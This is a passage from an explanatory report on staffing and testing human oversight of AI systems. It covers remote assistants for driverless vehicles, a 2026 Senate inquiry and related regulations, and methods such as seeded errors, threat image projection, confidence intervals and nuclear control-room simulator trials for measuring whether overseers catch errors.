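| Feedback on interventions | Comments for tutors and one visible change to the assistant | A regular report on what each flag changed |
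| Control over pace | A choice of which conversations to review | Permission to pause after an upsetting case |
| Contact with colleagues | A page for sharing conversations | Scheduled discussion of difficult cases |

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforcing breaks and rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. Rotation could relieve boredom and provide the contact with other people that oversight lacks. The tutors got much of that contact from teaching, but a full-time reviewer would need another source. People who do live monitoring should do their other work between turns at the display.

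Replying to reviewers takes fairly little time. If eight tutors each comment on five conversations a week, a developer who spends three minutes answering each comment needs two hours a week. The developer should explain what changed or why nothing did, so that the reviewer also learns which reports are useful. If the developer never acts on the reports, improving the inbox won't fix that and will make it more obvious.

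Letting reviewers set their own pace and choose their cases can leave gaps in coverage. If they can filter conversations, they may pick the interesting ones and miss errors in the dull ones. An organisation could randomly assign two of the five conversations a tutor reviews each week and let the tutor choose the other three. People who do live monitoring or answer urgent requests cannot choose their cases this way, but they can have a say in when they take breaks and which shifts they work.

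Contact with colleagues can also help reviewers agree on a common standard, which the tutors badly wanted, as long as reviewers record their own verdicts before discussing a case. Reviewers who see disturbing material should be able to talk with colleagues about how it affects them without having to describe the images again.

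## How are the remote staff of driverless vehicles selected, trained and scheduled?

Remote staff help driverless taxis and trucks in situations the software cannot interpret. They are the best-documented case of staff who oversee AI systems. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they hire, train and schedule these workers: Aurora (which runs driverless trucks), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, analyses their replies.

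The replies are good evidence of company policy but not of how well it works. No company reported what share of requests its staff answer correctly, and all of them knew that a critic of the industry might publish their letters.

### Advice and remote driving

A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates a vehicle in real time from somewhere else. A remote assistant only supplies information or suggests what to do, and the vehicle's software decides whether and how to do it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistant's role to that of a dispatcher who advises a human truck driver.

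According to Waymo's letter, its assistants' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each exchange usually lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool to take the next request from any vehicle. In a more serious case, after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

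Remote staff mostly help vehicles on request. Waymo says its assistants do not watch vehicles for signs of trouble, and Tesla's staff connect to a car only when software assigns them a request. If nobody responds, the vehicle should reach a safe state by itself. An Aurora truck, for example, would pull off the freeway.

Tesla and Waymo also let staff move a vehicle in rare cases. As a last resort, Tesla's operators can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Staff who move vehicles need to practise handling them through a video link, unlike staff who only answer questions.

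The work also changes as the software improves. Motional wrote in its letter that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. It gave no totals, so these shares don't show whether the number of interactions fell. Most interactions now concern other problems, so training based on 2022 requests would prepare staff badly.

### Hours and breaks

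Four companies described their shifts in some detail. Zoox said only that its staff take regular breaks and lunch periods, while Motional and Nuro gave no hours.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, by day or night, for three or four days a week | Lunch and further breaks away from the workstation, of unstated length |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes from start to finish, with 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 minutes worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
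| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours in the seat, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch; more if a team lead approves |
| Waymo | Examples of nine hours: 5 a.m.–2 p.m., 1–10 p.m. and 9 p.m.–6 a.m. | Assistants can log out when tired, and software reassigns their tasks |

May Mobility's schedule is the most cautious. Its five short breaks and lunch divide the active work into seven stretches averaging about an hour. Tesla's three breaks divide a longer working day into four stretches averaging almost two hours. That is longer than the 90 minutes that air traffic controllers' associations recommend at a radar display, although Tesla's staff wait for requests and do not watch a moving display continuously.

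Aurora's staff alternate between four-day and three-day weeks, so they average 42 hours a week before breaks. The 12-hour nights are the hardest part of this schedule to justify because accident risk rises late in a long shift. Whether they are acceptable depends on how often trucks request help at 5 a.m. and whether staff can rest between requests, and Aurora disclosed neither.

Waymo's example shifts overlap by an hour, which leaves time for handovers. The time difference between its offices could also reduce night work. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where it is noon the next day when it is 9 p.m. in Arizona. An assistant there could cover the whole Arizona night by working from noon to 9 p.m. local time. Waymo did not say whether it schedules them this way.

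Letting assistants log out at any moment suits work made up of short, separate requests, but it is less useful if they fear that frequent breaks will count against them. A company should therefore still set a minimum for breaks. May Mobility sets one, and also asks assistants before each shift whether they are rested and sober. Managers then make their own assessment.

The companies treat reports of fatigue differently. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report it and offers them time off for fatigue. May Mobility removes tired assistants from active work without disciplining them. Tesla lets operators stop if they report symptoms, but also warns in its letter that "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from duty and possibly dismissal. An operator who has already worked for an hour while tired may therefore hesitate to admit it.

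To limit distraction, Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, and May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Uber also banned phones before the Tempe crash, so a ban does little unless somebody enforces it.

### Selection and training

All seven companies check one or more of driving records, criminal backgrounds and drug use. They differ more in which licences they accept and how they train people.

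| Company | Licence and driving record | Other requirements | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence, five years' driving history, clean record | Drug and alcohol screening | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments |
| May Mobility | US licence, driving record check | Remote-operations experience; a relevant degree is an advantage | Simulations and certification, then supervised work with live vehicles |
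| Motional | US licence, with a few exceptions for disability | Background check | About 60 days in class, on a closed course and on the job |
| Nuro | US licence, clean record | Regular drug tests | A structured qualification programme |
| Tesla | US licence held for three years, clean record | Criminal check and drug test; ride-hailing experience is an advantage | Classroom and driving practice, then simulated cases and a team lead's approval |
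| Waymo | US or Philippine licence, five years' clean record | Drug test; tests of colour vision and spatial recognition | Certification for each type of request, repeated every six months |
| Zoox | Valid licence, driving record check | Background check, drug test, computer and communication skills | Initial training, with more when tools or service areas change |

Most of these checks show whether an applicant drives responsibly, but they are weaker evidence of whether the applicant can interpret an unfamiliar scene on a screen within seconds. Waymo's spatial test is the check most like the image test that airports use to select baggage screeners, but Waymo has not published evidence that people who score well on it make fewer mistakes on the job.

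Only Motional's letter gives a total length of training, which is 60 days. May Mobility describes the sequence of its training more precisely. Trainees must first pass tests of policy knowledge and simulated work. They then help live vehicles under supervision, first away from public roads and later on them, so their early mistakes are unlikely to endanger anyone.

Waymo's letter describes the most specialised system. Assistants must pass a test for each type of request. Software makes the initial assignment of each case and sends assistants only requests they have qualified to answer. An assistant might check car interiors for months before learning to suggest routes. Collisions and other complex emergencies go to the Event Response Team, a group of senior staff who all work in the United States.

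Certifying assistants by request type can make requests wait longer than the queueing formula used earlier predicts, because the formula assumes that any free person can take any request. If only ten of 70 assistants may answer one type, an eleventh simultaneous request of that type has to wait even if the other 60 people are idle. Training more people for each type shortens these waits, but every extra certificate adds tests that staff must repeat every six months.

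Six months is also a long gap for someone certified to handle rare events, so the quarterly simulations suggested earlier would be safer.

Managers also check performance after training. May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into simulations for the whole team to practise on. Tesla audits a random sample of cases and takes people off duty for coaching if they lack knowledge. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake until they have retrained. This protects the public from a repeat of the mistake, but gives assistants a reason to hide errors.

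Waymo measures assistants by correctness and handling time, and Motional measures them by successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Speed matters when a car is blocking a lane, but rewarding it heavily can encourage rushed decisions, as throughput targets can in queue review.

### Forty-three vehicles for each assistant

Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty at any given time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty. If each post took 5.8 employees to fill around the clock, as in the earlier example, Waymo would employ about 400 assistants in total, or one for every seven or eight vehicles. The other companies did not report comparable figures.

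The fleet also includes cars that are charging, under repair or parked because few people want a ride. If 60% of 3,000 cars were in service at one time, each assistant would cover about 26. The number might be much lower at four in the morning and higher on a busy Friday evening.

Waymo provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 trips an hour for each assistant on duty. This measure does not depend on how many cars are parked. How busy the assistants are depends on how often a trip produces a request that a person has to handle. In this table, each request is assumed to take 30 seconds.

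| Requests handled per trip | Requests per assistant per hour | Share of time occupied |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 1 | 34 | 28% |
| 3 | 102 | 85% |

The same 43 vehicles could leave an assistant almost idle or dangerously busy, depending on how often they request help. Outsiders can't tell which, because Waymo withheld its request rate as a trade secret. The company also argued that the number of requests would reveal little, since the software resolves the vast majority before an assistant answers. That is a fair objection to counting every request, but Waymo could publish the number that assistants handle and the time they spend on them, including time spent on requests that the car then resolves by itself.

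According to its letter, Zoox tracks in real time how busy its assistants are. If they have too much to do, it brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. The last option reduces the demand on staff, which most employers cannot do. Zoox did not say how busy its assistants must be before it withdraws cars, and doing so cannot help much in the first minutes of a sudden surge.

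San Francisco experienced such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Some of the stopped cars may not have been waiting for an assistant, but the long hold suggests that Waymo's staff could not keep up.

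### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer that led it to illegally pass a school bus loading students. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary, and the investigators have not determined the cause.

A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so drivers in both directions had to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle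 behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped correctly before the assistant intervened, so the case shows how human help can make a system less safe. It does not show that driverless cars are worse than people, because human drivers made the same illegal manoeuvre that morning. The investigators have not said what the assistant could see, how long they looked or whether the passing traffic influenced them.

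The incident also exposes a weakness in the companies' main safeguard, software that they all say will reject unsafe advice. This can work when the vehicle detects the danger itself, as when a Waymo car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was approaching. But a car that requests help because it cannot determine whether a bus's signals are active has no reliable way to check the answer. For questions like this, a company could require a second assistant to confirm independently any answer that allows the car to move. The car would wait a few seconds longer, but one assistant's mistake would no longer be enough to set it moving.

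The assistant's error was part of a larger problem. Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The violations continued, and the NTSB began investigating another that happened on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

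On 9 November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a review of whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police do not witness every violation. Public reports do not show how many of the other violations involved an assistant's advice.

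### Markey's criticisms

Markey's office objected most strongly to the companies' refusal to disclose how often their staff intervene, arguing that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. May Mobility wrote that companies count interventions differently, so a comparison could mislead. A regulator could solve that problem by defining what to count. The figure would be even more useful for judging staffing than autonomy, because a company with frequent requests for help and enough well-trained staff may be safer than one with rare requests and too few staff.

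Waymo was also the only company with assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of them had no US driving licence. Markey's office considers a foreign licence inadequate because road rules differ. Waymo says it trains its Philippine staff in local US road rules, requires good English and reserves the most complex cases for staff in the United States. A US licence would be some independent evidence that an assistant knows those rules, but it would not prevent every error, and the assistant who misjudged the school bus was working in Michigan.

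The third dispute concerns latency, the delay in sending information between vehicle and assistant. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its centres abroad. At 35 mph, a car travels about 1.6 metres in the extra tenth of a second. The extra delay could matter to a remote driver trying to avoid a collision, but it matters much less to an assistant who takes several seconds to respond to a stationary car. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

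When the report came out on 31 March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), he also planned a bill to set standards for assistants' location and qualifications, limit latency and require more reporting. The proposals include nothing on shifts, breaks or vehicle-to-staff ratios, which probably affect an assistant's performance more than a tenth of a second of delay does.

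### Rules on qualifications, ratios and hours

The United States has no federal standards for these jobs, so the most detailed American rules come from California, which updated its regulations in April 2026. The state treats the two roles differently:

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Held for three years, valid for the type of vehicle, with no negligent-operator points | Valid; a foreign licence is acceptable |
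| Training | Required | Required |
| Limit on hours | For heavy vehicles only: 11 hours of driving within 14 hours on duty | None listed |
| Vehicles per person | None listed | None listed |

California's DMV first proposed a permit for both roles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that it dropped the permit for assistants because they do not drive. The DMV added that assistants may change jobs often, which would make individual permits a burden on companies. But high turnover also means that many assistants are new, which is a reason to check their training carefully.

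As the California State Assembly points out, taxi and ride-hailing drivers in California may not drive for more than 12 hours in 24 without a six-hour break, but no such limit covers remote staff who advise a whole fleet of driverless taxis.

Since 1 July 2026, California has required a member of the remote staff who knows the vehicle's situation to answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. This rule adapts to a company's needs better than a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles would, because a company whose vehicles often cause trouble must employ more people to meet it. But it sets no time limit for answering requests from the vehicles themselves.

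Germany's rules, as adopted in 2021 and 2022, require a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate a driverless vehicle or approve a manoeuvre, and who normally needs an engineering or technician's qualification. This is much more demanding than requiring a driving licence, though it is not clear that an engineering degree helps someone recognise a school bus's signals. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that operate vehicles with nobody on board responsible for driving, but leaves detailed requirements to later regulations.

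Trial guidelines issued by China's transport ministry in December 2023 call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, 3,000 taxis in service would need 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo reported. This does not prove that Waymo has too few staff, because a safety officer who monitors three cars does a different job from an assistant who answers occasional questions. A fixed ratio also requires the same number of staff from a company whose software needs less help.

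Washington, DC, may choose a more flexible approach. A bill revised in November 2026 would let the city's regulator limit remote operators' hours, set ratios of operators to vehicles and require driving licences, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). To set a sensible ratio, the regulator would need the request rates that the companies have so far refused to disclose.

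## How can an organisation test whether its oversight staffing works?

Many rules require human oversight on the assumption that people can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green compared the tasks set by 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people generally cannot perform those tasks. He also thinks such policies do harm by giving false reassurance about faulty algorithms and helping agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

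An agency might accept a system because it expects its overseers to catch 90 of every 100 errors, letting only 10 through. If they actually catch 30, 70 get through, seven times as many as the agency agreed to.

Green would presume that oversight does not work until somebody shows that it does. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and support its oversight plan with evidence, including experiments before adoption. The public would then have to review and approve the case, and monitoring would continue afterwards. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his complaint about staffing, that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review.

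### Replies to Green

People do sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. Green himself cites staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screened child-welfare reports and overrode many of an algorithm's wrong risk scores. He also accepts that better design may help. The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues derived by argument might explain why oversight works in some places and fails in others.

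Weak oversight can be better than none if the organisation would have used the system anyway, since an overseer who catches 30% of errors still prevents some harm. This argument fails if people would not have accepted the system without the promise of oversight.

Green's conclusion is also about government decisions, where overseers mostly review queues. It applies less well to an operator who only has to stop a robot when an alarm sounds. And an experiment before adoption cannot reproduce months of routine, so an overseer might pass it and still become careless later.

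An organisation still needs to test its oversight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody knows whether a particular approval step works until the team deploying it has tried it. *READY or Not* (2026), which covers AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or, failing that, to state openly as an assumption.

### Threat image projection

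Airports already measure detection during ordinary work with seeded test cases, which are known errors inserted to see whether somebody catches them. Their method, threat image projection, adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how one European airport tested its baggage screeners. Software inserted a picture of a threat at a random position in the images of about 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether the software had put it there. If it had, the screener inspected the bag again without the picture, in case it also held a real threat. If it had not, staff examined the bag further. The software recorded whether the screener spotted each inserted picture. European rules require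 extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

Those uses are fair only if the scores reflect skill and not luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 inserted pictures shown to 728 screeners over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. Reliability rose with the number of pictures as the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts, where r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is:

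new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

| Use of the score | Reliability needed | Pictures per screener, average | Pictures per screener, last half-year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rough comparison of groups | 0.7 | 125 | 189 |
| Decisions that affect an individual | 0.8 | 214 | 324 |
| The same decisions, ideally | 0.9 | 481 | 728 |

In the last half-year, about four in five screeners had seen too few pictures for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. The test distinguished less well between screeners than before because nearly everyone was scoring close to the maximum. Screeners may have improved or come to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy pictures once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

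The scores partly predict how well screeners find real threats. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But hit rates were higher for inserted pictures than in the covert tests, so an airport should not expect a screener who scores 90% to find 90% of real weapons.

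One reason is that some inserted pictures look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners inspect images from a real airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. The overall effect was small. They estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

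Easy bags affected the detection rate much more. It was about ten percentage points lower when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of sparsely filled bags and trays. They recommend inserting more of the pictures into cluttered bags, because a terrorist would probably choose one.

### Seeding errors among AI outputs

The method is easiest to adapt to queue review. An organisation could put its AI system's past errors back into the queue in the usual format. The software must block these outputs from release, so that a wrong letter to a patient is not sent even if the reviewer approves it. After each verdict, it should show the reviewer what the error was.

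The queue should also contain outputs that experts have confirmed to be sound. The airport's system could not measure false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for harmless reasons such as too much liquid. With these outputs included, an organisation can calculate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and use them to calculate sensitivity and the response threshold.

An organisation could test overseers who answer requests by sending them a recorded case with a known answer, such as a school bus with its lights flashing, when no real request is waiting. For live monitoring, a simulator is safer, because a false fault on a live display could lead someone to stop a healthy system or overlook one that is failing.

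Errors planted in AI outputs to test reviewers can be too easy to spot. If a tester changes one figure in a report, for example, it may contradict the next paragraph. Real errors reused from earlier outputs look more natural, but somebody has already caught each of them, so they are probably easier to find than the errors nobody has caught. Experts could instead search a sample of approved outputs thoroughly for errors that reviewers missed, and use those in the tests.

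Seeding also makes errors artificially common. If 10,000 outputs contain 10 real errors and the organisation adds 200 seeded ones, reviewers meet 21 times as many errors as before, and 95% of them are tests. Because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, the measured hit rate will be higher than it would be without seeding. This effect is useful if the seeding is permanent, since reviewers may also catch more real errors, though probably with more false alarms. If the organisation seeds for a month and then stops, the measured rate will be too high for the work that follows. The organisation could seed at 0.5% in some weeks and 2% in others to see how much the hit rate depends on the seeding rate.

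Seeding can also create a new kind of complacency. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them their alarm was not a test. They therefore consider covert tests a necessary addition.

A seeded trial can also show how people respond when the AI fails in a particular way. CASRA's *Science Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which 112 trained screeners worked with software that highlights possible explosives. When the software highlighted a harmless area, they were worse at spotting a knife elsewhere in the image. Similarly, a reviewer might check the paragraph that an AI system marks as doubtful and miss an error in the next one.

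### How many seeded errors?

Suppose an overseer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. The observed hit rate is 80%, but the true rate could be well above or below that. A common formula for the 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If an overseer catches 40 of 50 errors in a test, the 95% Wilson interval for their true catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%, so they may miss anywhere from one error in nine to one in three. Even an overseer who catches all 50 could have a true miss rate of about 7%.

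Comparing two people is harder because both scores are uncertain. If one catches 40 of 50 seeded errors and the other catches 45, the difference is ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to 24. If their true catch rates are 80% and 90%, an organisation needs about 200 seeded errors per person to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 80% and 85%, it needs about 900 per person.

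Ranking overseers by their test scores is even less reliable. If 20 overseers all had a true hit rate of 80% and each saw 50 seeded errors, the best would typically score about 90% and the worst about 70%. A manager who sent the lowest scorer for retraining would be reacting to chance, and that person would probably score higher on the next test even without retraining.

Collecting enough cases to test one reviewer can take months. A reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day, 2% of them seeded, needs about 100 working days to see 200 seeded errors, and one who checks 50 a day needs almost a full working year. Testing the team as a whole is much quicker. If ten reviewers see 50 seeded errors each and catch 400 of the 500, the interval for their average hit rate narrows to about 76% to 83%, though it is somewhat wider if their abilities differ greatly. That is accurate enough to judge a staffing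 plan, because the plan applies to the whole team.

### Testing a nuclear control-room crew

Seeded errors measure detection in ordinary work, but they cannot show whether a crew is large enough for a rare emergency. American nuclear regulators use simulators to test that. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, wanted three people to run up to 12 of them from one control room (NuScale, 2021). Existing rules required a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor and did not cover more than two reactors run from one room. NuScale also wanted to drop the shift technical advisor, an engineer nuclear plants have had on duty since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

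NuScale started with a task analysis. For each task, it worked out how much time the operators would have, how long they would take, what they needed to know and how many people were required. It then assigned the tasks to posts. When it removed the advisor post, 27 tasks had to be reassigned. The supervisor already shared 17 of them, eight concerned emergency plans, and two were administrative jobs that could wait.

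According to NEI Magazine, NuScale then ran simulator trials in August 2016, in which two six-person crews each completed three demanding scenarios. The results were good enough for NuScale to test two three-person crews on three new scenarios. In one, the operators could not prevent damage to a reactor core. Another combined a severe event at one reactor with problems at a second, and the last affected every reactor at once.

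The US regulator, the NRC, watched recordings of the trials and judged the crews on three measures:

| Measure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Completion of each task, within its time limit if it had one | Crews met every time limit; one administrative task with no limit went unfinished |
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 | Averages of 10 to 28 for the different posts, with a peak of 80 |
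| Situation awareness | Questions about the state of the plant | 90% to 100% correct |

The highest score, 80, was for one supervisor's frustration, which the NRC considered reasonable in a scenario where nobody could succeed. The NRC also checked that the simulator matched the design, that the scenarios were hard enough and that the operators had not seen them in advance.

The NRC accepted the plan in May 2021, with conditions. The safety analysis must not rely on operators in any accident the plant is designed to withstand. Only two important human actions may remain, both simple enough for one person in the control room. The displays must keep certain features. If a plant gives the crew extra duties, such as firefighting, it must reassess the workload.

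Six successful trials are weak statistical evidence. A crew that fails 39% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all six independent trials. The NRC's decision makes sense mainly because the reactors require so little operator action. An AI system that depends on quick human intervention would need many more trials.

The trials also tested busy, alert people who knew they were being watched, so the results do not show whether three operators would notice a problem on a quiet night. All three were in the room when each scenario began, although the plan lets one be elsewhere on the site. The NRC accepted this because two people could take the necessary actions. A test of AI oversight should start with someone on a break if the rota allows that.

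The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) supported the plan but recommended an independent engineer alongside the crew during start-up, until operators had experience of running several reactors. It also warned that operators might become overconfident in the computerised displays and asked for drills in which the displays partly fail in confusing ways.

NuScale's *Human Factors Engineering Staffing and Qualification Results Summary Report* (2022) relies on the earlier trials to keep the crew of three for a later design with up to six larger reactors. NuScale still had to confirm that the tasks had not changed significantly. An organisation that updates its AI system faces the same problem, because a crew that succeeded with the old version may not succeed with the new one.

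### Cheaper indicators

Most review software already records how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the AI. These figures are almost free to collect, but they don't measure how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch.

Review time is most useful for finding checks that cannot have happened. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word output takes four minutes to read, so an approval after 15 seconds means the reviewer did not read it all. A long review time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been away from the desk, and people who know that short times look bad can leave a case open while doing something else. Experts may be fast because they know where to look.

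The override rate counts justified and mistaken overrides alike, so Green cautions against relying on it. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50. Both have an override rate of 5%, even if one corrected 40 errors and the other only five. The rate can also fall either because the AI has improved or because a reviewer has lost interest, and someone has to recheck a sample of cases to find out which. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing cases where reviewers agreed with the AI for rubber-stamping, and asking reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree.

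An organisation can measure disagreement between reviewers by having two people check the same outputs independently. Frequent disagreement suggests that the standard is unclear or that one of them is careless. Very little disagreement may mean that both are excellent or that both approve everything.

An organisation can also use the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate roughly how many errors both missed. If one finds 40 real errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they found 46, so both missed about four. This assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, both tend to miss the difficult ones, so the number missed is probably higher.

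### A test sequence

The sequence below combines the nuclear and airport methods. Nobody has tested it as a whole on AI oversight.

1. List the tasks in a quiet hour, a busy hour and an emergency, with the time available and the time needed for each. Use them to set a provisional workload that keeps utilisation below about 70%, a shift pattern and a number of staff.
2. Check that the controls work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests observing whether the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, whether a rejection blocks every route to the action, and whether a modified action needs fresh approval.
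3. Write down the pass marks before anyone sees a result: the lowest acceptable hit rate, the highest false alarm rate and the longest acceptable wait.
4. Run seeded trials at the planned pace and at a faster one, with the people who will do the job.
5. Repeat them over full shifts, including nights if the system will run at night, and compare the early and late parts of each turn.
6. Simulate a surge of requests or a serious failure with the smallest crew that the rota allows.
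7. Launch with a limited volume of work and more staff than the plan requires.

The whole confidence interval should be above the minimum hit rate. If the minimum is 75%, a result of 40 out of 50 is not good enough, because the true rate could be as low as 67%. A result of 400 out of 500 just passes, because the larger sample gives a narrower interval.

Step 5 needs the most data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 80% to 70% within a turn, the team needs about 290 seeded errors in each of the early and late parts. With ten overseers, that is 58 errors each across both parts. Detecting a five-point fall would take almost four times as many, so an organisation that cannot collect that many should choose the shorter turn.

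If the plan fails, the pattern of failures suggests what to change:

| Result | Change to try first |
|---|---|
| People miss more late in a turn | Shorter turns or more breaks |
| People miss more at the faster pace | Fewer cases per person |
| People miss one kind of error at any pace | Training, or a reviewer with different expertise |
| People answer correctly but too late | More staff on duty, or a system that can wait longer |
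| People catch errors but flag too many sound outputs | Clearer criteria and more feedback |

Each staffing change needs a new trial, because fixing one problem can create another. Shorter turns mean more handovers, and fewer cases per person may leave people bored.

After launch, the organisation should keep seeding at a low rate, audit a sample of approvals and review the results every few months. It can withdraw the extra staff once the hit rate and waiting times have stayed acceptable through some busy periods. It should repeat the relevant trials after an update to the AI system, a rise in volume or the loss of several experienced overseers. If results get worse between reviews, managers can shorten turns or reduce the workload immediately, but they should not lengthen turns or cut staff until a new trial supports the change.
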